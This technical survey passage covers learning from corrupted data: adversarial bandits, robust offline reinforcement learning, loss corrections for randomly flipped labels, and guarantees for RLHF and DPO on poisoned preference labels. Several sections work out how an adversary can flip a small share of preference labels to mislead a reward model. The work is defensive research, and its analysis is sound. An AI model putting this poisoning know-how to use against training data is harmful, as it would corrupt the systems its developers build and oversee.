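Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, studied a harder problem in which the true parameters θ can also change every round. Algorithms for this problem choose actions at random and divide each observed reward by the probability of the chosen action, to make up for rarely seeing unlikely actions. If an action has a probability of 1%, a change of 1 in its reward counts as 100. Against a weak adversary this averages out, because the factor of 100 applies only 1% of the time. A strong adversary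 can wait and change rewards only in rounds when the unlikely action is chosen. Di and Gu's algorithm limits each reward's influence using a measure of the action's uncertainty instead of the inverse probability. Its regret is of order √(dT log K) + dC, which is the best known rate without corruption plus the unavoidable dC. The best earlier bound was √(d³T) + dC. The new algorithm needs to know C, and the version for infinitely many actions would take time exponential in d.

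### An unknown budget

The amount of corruption, C, is rarely known in advance, so the algorithm in He et al. uses a guess. If C is no larger than the guess, the regret is of order d√T + d · guess, which is still of order d√T when the guess is √T. If C is larger than the guess, the algorithm may lose reward in every round.

A better algorithm cannot avoid this problem against a strong adversary. Suppose a learner has a regret of at most 1,000 over a million rounds without corruption. If arm 1 is worth 0.5 and arm 2 is worth 0, it can try arm 2 at most 2,000 times on average. Now suppose arm 2 is worth 1, but an adversary changes its reward to 0 whenever the learner tries it. The learner sees the same rewards as before, so it behaves the same way. The adversary changes about 2,000 rewards, or 0.2% of the total, and the learner loses 0.5 in nearly every round. For problems with d features,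 He and colleagues show that a corruption budget of order R/d is enough to cause such a loss, where R is the algorithm's regret without corruption, so a learner that does better on clean rewards can tolerate less corruption.

A weak adversary would have to change arm 2's reward in all million rounds. Against weak adversaries, a learner that doesn't know C can do about as well as one that does. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) presents a method that runs several algorithms side by side, each designed for a different value of C, and picks one at random in each round. An algorithm designed for a large C is safe but explores more than necessary, while one designed for a small C is efficient but may fail. The method divides the rounds so that no single algorithm can add much regret, and it stops relying on an algorithm that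 collects less reward than its assumed C can explain. The regret is of order √T + C. Earlier methods had a term of C², which made their bounds useless once C reached √T.

### Corrupted transitions

The result of Wei and colleagues covers Markov decision processes with a finite number of states, where the adversary may corrupt the transitions (which state follows an action) as well as the rewards. Corrupted transitions do more harm. Even when an adversary chooses new rewards in every episode, some algorithms have regret that grows only with √T, if regret is measured as though the chosen rewards were the true ones. But if the adversary controls the transitions completely, regret must grow exponentially with the number of steps in an episode, according to earlier work summarized in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour,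 2026).

If a budget limits the adversary's total corruption, the best possible regret over T episodes is of order √T plus the total corruption of rewards and transitions. But a single faulty step in each episode, such as one vulnerable router in a network, makes the total corruption proportional to T, so this bound also grows linearly with T. Schlisselberg and colleagues handle this case by keeping separate statistics for each outcome of the faulty steps. Their algorithm's regret still grows with √T and is exponential only in the number of faulty steps. With 10 states, 2 actions and 20 steps per episode, the factor under the square root that depends on the number of states and actions is 20² if one step is faulty and 20²⁰ if all are.

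When the learner does not know the transitions, the regret can be smaller if the adversary does not change them. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) gives a bound of order U + √(UC), where U grows only with the square of log T and shrinks as the gap between the best action and the others widens. The one-step setting common for language models has no transitions to corrupt.

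### A fixed dataset

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) analyses how well a learner can do with a fixed dataset of numeric rewards. The dataset has N records, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The adversary may replace up to εN whole records with anything. Rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, and an episode has H steps. A table of separate state-action pairs is the special case where d is the number of pairs.

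Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a suboptimality gap smaller than order

d · H · ε.

The proof uses the pigeonhole principle. Suppose there are 1,000 state-action pairs and a million records. The pair with the fewest records, B, has at most 1,000. An adversary with ε = 0.1% can alter 1,000 records, which is enough to replace every record of B.

Let another pair, A, have a reward of 0.5 and all pairs other than A and B have a reward of 0. Consider two possible worlds.

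- B is worth 0, and the adversary does nothing.
- B is worth 1, and the adversary changes all its rewards to 0.

The dataset is the same in both worlds. Choosing A loses 0.5 per step if B is worth 1, and choosing B loses 0.5 per step if B is worth 0. Choosing between them at random still loses at least 0.25 per step in one of the worlds. Over 100 steps, that is a loss of at least 25 out of a possible 100, even though 99.9% of the records are correct. For smaller ε, Zhang and colleagues set the rewards of A and B to dε/2 and dε. The adversary's budget is then just large enough to change the positive rewards recorded for B, and the loss shrinks in proportion to ε.

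This holds even if the learner decides in advance how often the dataset should include each pair, because at least one pair must have no more than an average share. The adversary needs to change only rewards. In many standard problems of robust statistics, such as estimating a mean, the error caused by corruption does not grow with the dimension. Here the error does grow, because the learner has to solve d estimation problems with one dataset and the adversary can concentrate all its changes on one of them. Once d reaches 1/ε, no useful guarantee is possible.

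### Robust least-squares value iteration

Zhang and colleagues also give an algorithm that comes close to this limit. It splits the records at random into H parts, one for each step of an episode, and works backwards from the last step.

1. For each record in the current part, add the reward to the estimated value of the next state. After the last step, that value is zero.
2. Predict these sums from the features of the state and action, using a form of linear regression that tolerates a share ε of arbitrary records.
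3. If the data cover some actions poorly, subtract a penalty that grows with the uncertainty of the prediction.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, and use that result as the state's value in the step before.

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) builds on the same regression guarantee for corrupted preference data.

With full coverage, every direction of the feature space has a coverage of at least ξ, and the algorithm needs no penalty. Its suboptimality gap has two parts. One comes from ordinary noise and shrinks with 1/√N. The other is of order

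(σ + H) · H² · ε/ξ,

where σ is the size of the noise in the rewards. N does not appear in it, so even infinite data would leave this gap. For one-step episodes with ε = 0.001 and ξ = 0.1, it is about 0.01 times a constant, whether there are a million records or a billion. If ξ falls to 0.01, the gap is ten times as large, because the adversary can concentrate on the direction with the least data. Since ξ can be at most 1/d, the gap is at least of order H³dε, which matches the lower bound except for the powers of H.

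When a dataset doesn't cover everything, as is usual, Zhang and colleagues require only that it cover a comparison policy. They measure this coverage with κ. For separate state-action pairs, κ is the largest ratio of how often the policy visits a pair to how often the pair appears in the data. If the policy chooses an action half the time and only 5% of the records show it, κ is at least 10. The penalty discourages the learner from choosing actions with little data, and the learned policy is nearly as good as any policy with a small κ. The permanent part of the gap now grows with √(κε). For ε = 0.001, √ε is about 0.032, or 32 times ε itself. Zhang and colleagues left open whether a better penalty could remove the square root.

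### Why offline learners need to know ε

The penalty depends on ε, and Zhang and colleagues prove that without full coverage a learner must know ε. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records from two arms. Arm 1 appears in only 100 of them, each with a reward of 1. Arm 2 appears in the other 9,900, with an average reward of 0.5. A learner that doesn't know ε cannot tell whether the data are clean and arm 1 is better, or an adversary has changed 1% of the records and arm 1 is worth 0.

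A method that finds the best arm in every clean dataset, given enough data, must choose arm 1. If the adversary changed the rewards, that choice loses 0.5 per round. A learner that knows ε is 1% can infer that all the evidence for arm 1 may be false, so it chooses arm 2. Arm 2 is the wrong choice if the data are clean, but choosing it does not break the guarantee, because κ is 100 for arm 1 and √(κε) is therefore 1.

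An online learner can try arm 1 more often. If it tries both arms equally often, an adversary who alters 1% of all rewards can shift arm 1's average by at most 0.02. Zhang and colleagues cite an online algorithm that comes within order √(κε) of the best policy for any unknown ε, if it has an exploration policy that covers the relevant actions. However, the extra exploration reduces the total reward. A learner that tries a bad arm in half of all rounds has regret proportional to T even without corruption, so the lower bound for unknown budgets does not rule out its success against a strong adversary. Online learning helps most when only the final policy matters or when the adversary is weak.

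### Beyond linear features

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extends uncertainty weighting to fixed datasets and to nonlinear functions such as neural networks. The adversary corrupts rewards and transitions during data collection but does not directly choose the recorded states and actions. A record's uncertainty is the largest disagreement about it between any two functions in the function class, relative to how much those two disagree on the whole dataset.

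Offline, the weights create a circular problem, because each weight depends on the uncertainty and the uncertainty depends on all the weights. Ye and colleagues start with equal weights and recompute them until none changes by more than a factor of two, which is accurate enough for the proof. For n episodes with total corruption ζ, the corruption adds a term of order

ζ/(nξ)

to the suboptimality gap. Here ξ measures coverage for general functions: if two functions differ anywhere, they must also differ by a certain amount on average over the data. In the linear case with the best possible coverage, the term becomes dζ/n, which matches the lower bound. It is proportional to the corruption, not to its square root, but the algorithm must know ζ. Ye and colleagues leave the case of an unknown ζ open.

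The exact uncertainty is hard to compute for neural networks, so Ye and colleagues used the disagreement among ten networks in their experiments. They also tuned the strength of the weighting instead of deriving it from a known ζ. They trained three simulated robots on data with corrupted rewards or transitions. The average return over all twelve tests was 2,213 with the weights and 1,084 for the same method without them. Under adversarial changes to the rewards, the HalfCheetah robot scored 1,017 with the weights and 243 without. Under random changes to its rewards, a standard method without weights did just as well, at about 7,300.

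The error can stay small even with many features if most of them are irrelevant. In *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, Tran, Nika and colleagues (2025) assume that only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, and that the learner doesn't know which. When the data cover only a good policy, the permanent part of the gap is of order √(sκε) for a fixed episode length, whereas the earlier bound had d in place of s. The guarantee is therefore useful even when there are more features than records. However, the estimator that achieves it is too slow for large problems, and a faster one has √ε in place of ε in its regression error.

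## Theory: learning from labels flipped at random

An adversary puts errors where they do the most damage, but random flips are not targeted, and a learner can remove their effect on average if the flip rate is known. Researchers first worked this out for classification, in which a program uses examples that people have labelled to learn to sort others into classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. Training a reward model is also classification, with pairs of outputs as the examples.

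Let z be the model's score for the labelled class, positive if the model's prediction matches the label. For a pair of outputs, z is the reward of the output marked as preferred minus the reward of the other. The loss ℓ(z) is low when z is high. Reward models and DPO use the logistic loss, ℓ(z) = −log σ(z). Flipping a label reverses the sign of z, so the learner computes ℓ(−z) instead of ℓ(z).

### The unbiased loss

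Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, replace ℓ with a corrected loss ℓ̃ whose average over the random flips equals the clean loss. If every label has the same flip rate ρ, this requires

(1 − ρ) ℓ̃(z) + ρ ℓ̃(−z) = ℓ(z),

and the same equation with z and −z exchanged. These are two linear equations in two unknowns, and their solution is

ℓ̃(z) = [(1 − ρ) ℓ(z) − ρ ℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ρ).

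At ρ = 0.2 the weights are 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 and −0.2/0.6 = −0.33. Suppose the model scores the right output 1 higher than the wrong one. The logistic loss is then 0.313 for a correct label and 1.313 for a flipped one, and the corrected losses are −0.020 and 1.647. With 80% of labels correct, the corrected losses average 0.313, which is the original loss for a correct label.

For the logistic loss the formula becomes simpler, because ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z. The corrected loss is then

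ℓ(z) − ρz/(1 − 2ρ),

which at ρ = 0.2 is the ordinary loss minus a third of the gap. Subtracting a straight line leaves the curvature unchanged, so a convex training problem stays convex. Natarajan and colleagues show that the squared loss also has this property. The hinge loss, which is zero once z reaches 1, does not, and they give a convex approximation for it.

The drawback is that the corrected losses are more spread out. At any gap, the difference between the losses for a correct and a flipped label is 1/(1 − 2ρ) times as large as it is without the correction, and the bound on the error from a finite sample grows by a similar factor. The value of 1/(1 − 2ρ) is about 1.7 at ρ = 0.2, 5 at ρ = 0.4 and 50 at ρ = 0.49. At ρ = 0.5 the labels carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

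### Transition matrices

In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) extend the correction to any number of classes. They collect the flip probabilities in a transition matrix T, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of class i receives the label j. With two classes and ρ = 0.2, each row of T contains 0.8 and 0.2, and each row of its inverse contains 1.33 and −0.33. Multiplying the losses by this inverse gives the unbiased loss again. They call this method backward correction.

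Their forward correction changes the predictions and leaves the loss alone. If the model gives the labelled class a probability p, the learner first works out how often that label should appear after flipping, and then takes the logarithm:

−log[(1 − ρ)p + ρ(1 − p)].

With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, this loss has the same minimizer as the clean loss, although its average does not equal the clean loss. The method needs no matrix inversion.

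Patrini and colleagues tested backward and forward correction on images of handwritten digits after relabelling several digits as similar-looking ones, such as 2 as 7, with a probability of 60%. Accuracy was 53% without correction. When the learner knew T, accuracy rose to 93% with backward correction and 97% with forward correction. They suspect that forward correction does better for numerical reasons, since both methods are optimal in the limit of infinite data. When the learner had to estimate T from the noisy labels, accuracy fell to 67% with backward correction and 65% with forward correction.

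### Symmetric losses

Some losses need no correction. A loss is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals a constant K for every z. Its average over random flips is

(1 − ρ) ℓ(z) + ρ ℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ρ) ℓ(z) + ρK.

This is the clean loss, scaled down and shifted by a constant. For any ρ below one half, the same model minimises both losses, so training does not require knowing ρ. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), is symmetric with K = 1, but the logistic loss is not symmetric, because its values at z and −z sum to 1.39 when z = 0 and 4.04 when z = 4.

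Symmetric losses are harder to train with. Patrini and colleagues found that the sigmoid loss levelled off too early in deep networks. Another symmetric loss, 1 − z, has no lower limit. Training with it either failed to converge or gave very poor results, so they had to add a layer that keeps the scores in a moderate range.

Symmetric losses also fail to recover how much better one output is than another, though they do recover which is better. Suppose 74% of labels favour output A over output B. The average sigmoid loss keeps falling as the gap between their rewards grows in A's favour, so no finite gap minimises it. The same is true at 51% or 99%.

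### What uncorrected flips do to a reward model

Random label flips, if not corrected for, shrink the learned reward gap between two outputs but keep their order. Suppose judges would prefer A to B 90% of the time, and 20% of the labels are flipped at random. The labels then favor A 74% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model equates the reward gap with the log-odds, so the estimated gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

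If a third output, C, loses to B as often as B loses to A, the true gap between A and C is 4.39, and judges would prefer A to C 98.8% of the time. The flips reduce that share to 79%, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.34. But score gaps add, so if A leads B by 1.05 and B leads C by 1.05, A must lead C by 2.09 (adding the unrounded gaps), not 1.34. No set of scores can therefore fit all three comparisons.

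The flips cause this conflict because they impose a ceiling. However much better an output is, it cannot win more than 80% of the labels, so no observed gap exceeds log 4 = 1.39, and large gaps shrink far more than small ones. Training on equal numbers of all three comparisons produces a compromise that puts A ahead of B by 0.82, while training only on comparisons of A and B would give a gap of 1.05. The learned reward therefore depends on which pairs the developers collected.

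Random flips are guaranteed to preserve the order of two outputs only if judges compare them directly. Take four outputs, D, E, F and G, with true scores of 5, 4, 2 and 0, and suppose the dataset compares D with G, E with F, and F with G. The flips shrink the gap of 5 between D and G to 1.36, and each of the two gaps of 2 to 0.99. The learner therefore places D 1.36 above G and E 1.97 above G, which wrongly ranks E above D. More labels on the same pairs would not correct the error. Since annotators compare few of the answers that a language model can produce, a reward model has to infer most orderings indirectly.

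### Corrections for preference labels

The most common remedy is label smoothing, which treats each label as only probably right. In DPO it goes by the name of conservative DPO, and its loss is

(1 − ρ) ℓ(z) + ρ ℓ(−z).

Smoothing moves the learned gap in the wrong direction. For A and B, the loss is lowest where σ(z) = 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.64, as if the labels had been flipped at random a second time. The gap drops from 1.05 to 0.59, while the true gap is 2.20. Smoothing does protect against overconfidence. It keeps the loss-minimizing gap at or below 1.39, even for a pair with only one label, where the gap could otherwise grow without limit.

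Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply the unbiased loss instead. They start from the log-odds, which flips distort, and look for a quantity whose log-odds are the same with and without noise. They arrive at

σ(z)^(1 − ρ) / σ(−z)^ρ.

Its negative logarithm, divided by 1 − 2ρ, is the unbiased loss. Setting z to the implicit reward gap of DPO gives robust DPO. Setting z to the difference between two scores gives a corrected reward model for RLHF. The same correction also works for preference methods that use the hinge or squared loss.

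For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d features, up to normalisation, and n labelled pairs that cover every direction of the feature space, Chowdhury and colleagues bound the error in the learned parameters by order

1/(γβ(1 − 2ρ)) · √(d/n),

from which they derive a guarantee for the trained policy. To reach the same bound as on clean labels, the learner needs 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many pairs, which is 2.8 times as many at ρ = 0.2 and 25 times at ρ = 0.4.

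Forward correction also carries over, and Xu and colleagues build their method on it, with a separate flip rate for each pair. The theorem of Patrini and colleagues shows that the corrected loss still leads to the right model, although its average value is biased, as Chowdhury and colleagues object.

The table compares the losses at ρ = 0.2. The third column gives the gap between A and B that a model trained with each loss would learn from unlimited labels. The last column gives the slope of each loss for a single label that contradicts a gap of 4, which measures how strongly that label influences the model.

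| Loss | Formula | Learned gap (true gap 2.20) | Pull of a contradicting label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ℓ(z) | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| Label smoothing | (1 − ρ) ℓ(z) + ρ ℓ(−z) | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Unbiased | [(1 − ρ) ℓ(z) − ρ ℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ρ) | 2.20 | 1.32 |
| Forward | −log[(1 − ρ) σ(z) + ρ σ(−z)] | 2.20 | 0.05 |
| Sigmoid | σ(−z) | No finite value | 0.02 |

The unbiased loss gives a flipped label more influence than the ordinary loss does, but compensates by also strengthening correct labels. At a gap of 4, a correct label has a pull of 0.35, compared with 0.02 under the ordinary loss. Four correct labels and one flipped one then nearly cancel, leaving the small pull of clean data. This works only if the model cannot treat each pair separately. Preference datasets often have one label per pair, and the pull of the unbiased loss never falls below a third. A network that memorises its data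 can therefore lower the loss without limit by widening every gap, including those with flipped labels. Chowdhury and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem by assuming bounded parameters.

Forward correction gives almost no weight to a label that contradicts a confident model. This limits the harm from flipped labels, but if the model is wrong by 4 points, correct labels barely change it either.

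Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use symmetric losses for both reward models and DPO. The missing gap sizes matter here because RLHF puts the score into an exponent, but Nishimori and colleagues prove that the right order is enough for some improvement. The optimal policy multiplies each output's probability by a factor that rises with its score, so if the scores rank all outputs correctly, probability moves from worse outputs to better ones and the policy earns more true reward than the reference policy. The theorem does not give the size of this improvement. β also loses its usual meaning, because it sets the strength of the KL penalty relative to the size of the scores. The proof assumes unlimited data containing every possible pair, so it would not settle the order of D and E above.

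### Flips that favour one side

In classification, one class's labels are often flipped more frequently than the other's, and this can change which class looks more likely. Suppose a film review has a 60% chance of being positive, and annotators flip 30% of positive labels but only 10% of negative ones. The chance that the observed label is positive is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46, so negative looks more likely. Natarajan and colleagues handle this by giving each class its own flip rate, and the two rates must add up to less than 1.

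In preference data, the classes are usually the answers' positions on a screen. Annotators may wrongly click on the left answer more often than the right one, but if each pair appears equally often in both orders, the two flip rates average to a single rate. Nishimori and colleagues use this swapping to extend their guarantee to unequal flip rates.

They also mention annotators who favour answers from GPT-4 over those from GPT-3 regardless of quality. Swapping the answers' positions does not remove this bias, because it depends on which model wrote the answer. If careful judges would choose the GPT-4 answer 40% of the time, and annotators flip 40% of the labels that favour GPT-3, the GPT-4 answer wins 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64% of the labels. A model trained with any loss in the table would then learn the wrong order.

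### Finding out the flip rate

The unbiased and forward losses need a value for ρ, and too high a value does more harm than too low a one. Both effectively estimate the clean share as

p = (observed share − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ).

The observed share for A and B is 0.74. Assuming ρ = 0.1 gives p = 0.80 and a gap of 1.39, which is still closer to the true gap than the uncorrected one. Assuming ρ = 0.3 gives p = 1.1, which is above 1 and so impossible for a probability, and the learner widens the gap without limit.

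Data collectors know the flip rate ρ exactly if they flip the labels themselves to protect privacy, as in the setting of Zhou and colleagues. Otherwise, Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning ρ by cross-validation, which means trying several values and checking each on held-out data.

Patrini and colleagues estimate the flip probabilities from "perfect examples", which certainly belong to one class. Other researchers call them anchor points. If every careful judge would prefer one output of a pair, any label for the other output must be a flip, so the preferred output's observed share of labels is exactly 1 − ρ. To find such examples, the learner trains a first model on the noisy labels and picks the examples with the most confident predictions. It then estimates the flip probabilities from those predictions. Under Bradley-Terry no pair is quite perfect, but a reward gap of 5 comes close,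 giving an observed share of 0.796 instead of 0.8 when ρ = 0.2.

The first model has to predict the noisy labels accurately, which is hard with many classes and little data. On images from 100 classes, with 60% of labels moved to a related class, forward correction reached 68% accuracy with the true matrix and 16% with the estimated one, compared with 17% without correction. Preference labels have only two classes, so their matrix has far fewer entries to estimate.

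The conflict between A, B and C can also help the learner estimate ρ. If the learner assumes ρ = 0.1, the two shares of 0.74 imply that A should win 85% of the labels against C. If it assumes ρ = 0.2, they imply 79%, which matches the observed share. But this estimate relies entirely on the Bradley-Terry model. Judges whose real choices depart from that model could produce the same three shares without any flips.

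Even then, the learner must assume that the flip rate ρ is below one half, because reversing all preferences and changing ρ from 0.2 to 0.8 leaves every observed share unchanged. The no-free-lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues relies on the same kind of symmetry.

### Flip rates that differ between pairs

Real flip rates probably vary from pair to pair, and applying the same correction to every pair can then give worse results than applying none. Suppose half the pairs are clear-cut, with a clean share of 0.95 and a flip rate of 5%, and the other half are close calls, with a clean share of 0.60 and a flip rate of 35%. The average flip rate is 20%.

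| Pairs | Observed share | True gap | Gap without correction | Gap corrected with ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-cut | 0.905 | 2.94 | 2.25 | No finite value |
| Close calls | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The correction helps a little on the close calls but overshoots on the clear-cut pairs, where the labels were nearly right to begin with.

If each pair has its own flip rate, the formulas stay the same, but the labels no longer determine a unique solution. An observed share of 0.74 fits a clean share of 0.90 with 20% flips or a clean share of 0.74 with none. If rates can exceed one half, it also fits a clean share of 0.10 with 80% flips, so the labels no longer determine even which response is preferred. Comparing several pairs no longer helps. The observed shares for A, B and C fit the true gaps of 2.20, 2.20 and 4.39 with a flip rate of 20% throughout, but they fit gaps of 1.5,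 1.5 and 3 equally well with rates of 12%, 12% and 18%. Statisticians call such quantities unidentifiable, meaning that no amount of data can distinguish between the candidates.

Flips do less harm to a learner that needs only the order. If every flip rate is below one half, the majority label for each pair is still right, and a symmetric loss only gives less weight to pairs with many flips. A flexible enough model can then rank every directly compared pair correctly. A less flexible model has to accept errors on some pairs to avoid errors on others, and the unequal weights can change which pairs it gets wrong. Nishimori and colleagues leave this kind of noise to future work.

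Anchor points help less when the flip rate varies between pairs than when it is constant, because they give the rate only at the anchor points themselves. These are the most clear-cut pairs, so they probably have the fewest flips. In the example above, applying their rate to close calls would give an estimate of 5%, when the true rate is 35%.

Another approach is to assume that flip rates follow a simple rule. Xu and colleagues compute them by logistic regression from a few features, such as the length of the answers. They prove that their method learns the correct policy if it is given the correct flip rates, and the correct flip rates if the policy's predictions are correct. Neither theorem covers the actual procedure, which starts with both unknown and updates them in turn. If the estimated flip rate for a pair exceeds one half, their loss can reverse the label. This corrects a label that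 annotators usually get wrong, but a mistaken estimate would make a correct label wrong.

Clean labels give a more direct estimate of the flip rate. Suppose careful experts prefer the first output in 60% of a group of similar pairs, while ordinary labels favour it in 53%. If the flip rate is the same throughout the group, it must be (0.60 − 0.53)/(2 × 0.60 − 1) = 35%. The experts need to label only a sample from each group, but they must do this for every kind of pair on which the flip rate might differ. The estimate is also sensitive to small errors in the experts' share when they are almost evenly split. If their true share were 58%, the estimated flip rate would be 31%.

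*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automates this idea for ratings of single answers, such as likes. It keeps clean labels for 5% of the training data. A small network predicts two flip rates for each answer, one for each direction, and uses them to estimate the true ratings from the noisy ones. Training adjusts the network until these estimates match the clean ratings of similar answers. A reward model then learns from all the noisy ratings with the unbiased loss, using each answer's own pair of flip rates.

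Pan and colleagues prove that the estimated rates converge to the true ones, but they rely on a strong assumption. Every neighbourhood of similar answers must contain both truly good and truly bad ones, and the estimated ratings must become correct for both groups. Given this assumption, convergence follows from a few lines of algebra. In their tests, replacing the individual rates with a single rate removed much of the benefit. They leave comparisons between two answers to future work.

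*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* describes a method that drops suspect examples instead of estimating flip rates. The method matches a fixed share of the labelled answers, chosen by the developers, to the reward model's predictions for similar answers, and leaves out the answers whose labels fit worst. An isolated error stands out among the labels of similar answers, but a bias that affects all of them in the same way does not, so the method keeps the biased labels.

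## Theory: guarantees for policies trained on corrupted preferences

If labels flip at random at a known rate, a corrected loss recovers the right scores. Developers also need to know how good a policy trained on those scores will be, and what happens if an adversary chooses some of the labels. Zhou and colleagues answer both questions with one argument that covers RLHF and DPO.

### From labels to a policy

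Zhou and colleagues assume that the true reward of an output is θ·φ, where φ is a known vector of d features with length at most 1 and θ is an unknown vector. Under Bradley-Terry, a label then favours A over B with probability σ(θ·(φ_A − φ_B)). Estimating θ from such labels is logistic regression with the feature difference φ_A − φ_B as the input, so the coverage ξ refers to these differences.

The guarantee follows in three steps if the data cover every direction, an adversary sets a fraction ε of the n labels, and the learner uses the ordinary loss.

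1. On clean data, the average loss is flat at the true θ, apart from sampling noise. A label enters the slope of the loss only as a 0 or a 1, so changing one label tilts the loss by at most about 1/n. Changing εn labels tilts it by at most about ε.
2. The loss curves upwards in every direction, with a curvature of order γξ or more. Its minimum therefore lies within order ε/(γξ) of the true θ.
3. The learned policy picks the outputs with the highest estimated reward. If the estimate of θ is off by e, no output's estimated reward is off by more than e. The policy may overrate its own choice by e and underrate the best one by e, so it loses at most 2e.

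If the data collectors also flip labels at a known rate ρ, after the adversary has acted, the learner uses the unbiased loss. The suboptimality gap is then at most of order

ε/(γξ) + 1/((1 − 2ρ)γξ√n).

The second term comes from chance and vanishes as the dataset grows. At ρ = 0.3, it is 2.5 times as large as without flips, so the learner needs 6.25 times as much data to compensate. The first term comes from the adversary and does not shrink with more data. With ε = 1% and ρ = 0.3, it exceeds the second term beyond about 62,500 pairs, ignoring constants, and more labels then help little.

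The learner needs no special defence to get this bound and need not know ε. A false label can be wrong by at most 1, whereas an altered record with numeric rewards could contain any number, so Zhang and colleagues had to use robust regression in that setting.

The same approach improves the guarantee for the robust DPO loss of Chowdhury and colleagues. Their bound for the trained policy shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Zhou and colleagues prove a rate of n^(−1/2) for the same loss, so halving the bound takes four times as much.

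Full coverage is a strong assumption when there are many features, because ξ can be at most 1/d. Suppose d is 4,096, a common width for the last layer of a language model, ε is 0.1%, and no reward gap exceeds 1. The first term is then about 21, but no policy can lose more than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

### What comparisons cost

For numeric rewards, the lasting error with full coverage is of order ε/ξ in one-step problems. For preference labels it is larger by a factor of 1/γ. If B is the largest reward gap that the theorem allows, the minimum slope is

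γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)),

which makes 1/γ about 5 for B = 1 and about 150 for B = 5. A gap of 5 is not exotic: it means that judges pick the better output 99.3% of the time. With ten features, the best possible coverage and ε at 0.1%, the numeric bound is 0.01. The preference bound is 0.05 for B = 1 and 1.5 for B = 5.

The factor arises because the logistic curve is flat at large reward gaps, where a small change in the labels shifts the estimated gap more. Suppose an adversary flips 1% of the labels for a pair so that they favor the worse output. A learner that sees only this pair estimates a true gap of 1 as 0.95, but a true gap of 5 as 4.08.

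Zhou and colleagues find the factor in nearly all published bounds for RLHF but do not prove that it is necessary. The lower bound that they carry over from numeric rewards is of order dε, without γ. For a fixed dataset, however, a small example settles whether the factor is necessary. Let R be a poor output that scores 0. Two other outputs, A and B, score 5 and 4 in an unknown order, and the learner has to find out which is better. Half of the dataset compares A with R, and the other half compares B with R.

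The output with a score of 5 beats R in 99.3% of its comparisons, and the output with a score of 4 does so in 98.2%. An adversary can therefore make them look identical by flipping 1.1% of the better output's labels, which is 0.56% of the dataset. The learner then receives the same data whichever output is better, and whichever one it picks, it loses 1 if the other is better. With numeric rewards between 0 and 5, the adversary would have to alter 10% of the records to do the same. If the two scores were 1 and 0, it would have to flip 11.6% of the dataset's labels.

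This weakness comes from the choice of pairs. Labels that compare A directly with B would come from the steep part of the curve, where an adversary has to flip far more of them. Developers can therefore make their data harder to corrupt by collecting pairs of similar quality, although annotators probably make more honest mistakes on such pairs. Zhou and colleagues' bound does not improve with this choice, because its γ is the smallest slope over all allowed gaps, not just those in the data.

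### Privacy flips before or after the adversary

Data collectors who flip labels for privacy should care when an attack happens. The unbiased loss multiplies the influence of each label by 1/(1 − 2ρ). If a dishonest annotator submits a false label before the random flip, the flip sometimes reverses it, and on average this cancels the extra influence. If an intruder edits the stored labels after the flips, nothing cancels it. The lasting error is then

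ε/((1 − 2ρ)γξ),

or 2.5 times as large at ρ = 0.3. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that no algorithm can avoid this, since the same penalty is known to be unavoidable in the simpler problem of estimating an average.

They also looked for the effect outside the linear setting by training GPT-2 Large with robust DPO on 1,697 synthetic pairs of financial decisions. They corrupted 10% of the labels either before or after the privacy flips. A larger language model then judged how often the trained model's answers beat those of the model before preference training.

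| Privacy flip rate | Win rate, corruption first | Win rate, corruption last |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 69.6% | 65.4% |
| 38% | 64.4% | 58.6% |

The results agree with the theory but are weak evidence for it. The standard deviation over five runs was between 2.6 and 5.1 points. Applying the simulated corruption last also left more wrong labels in the dataset, about 34% compared with 32% in the first row, which could explain part of the difference.

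### Coverage of one policy or of all

A weaker assumption is that the data cover one comparison policy well. For numeric rewards, Zhang and colleagues handled this case by penalising uncertain actions. Zhou and colleagues apply the same principle, pessimism, to RLHF. The learner collects all parameter vectors that could plausibly have produced the data, allowing for chance and for a share ε of false labels. It values each policy under the vector least favourable to that policy, then chooses the policy with the highest value. Since comparisons depend only on differences in reward, it measures each policy's value relative to a fixed reference policy.

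With high probability the true θ is among the collected vectors, so no policy is worse than its pessimistic value. If the data cover the comparison policy, its pessimistic value is close to its true value, and the learned policy has a pessimistic value at least as high. Other policies may be poorly covered, but then their pessimistic values are low and the learner avoids them. The lasting error is of order

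√(dκε)/γ,

where κ is large if the comparison policy differs from the reference policy in ways that are rare in the data. As with numeric rewards, the error grows with √ε instead of ε, and the learner must know ε to decide how many vectors to collect.

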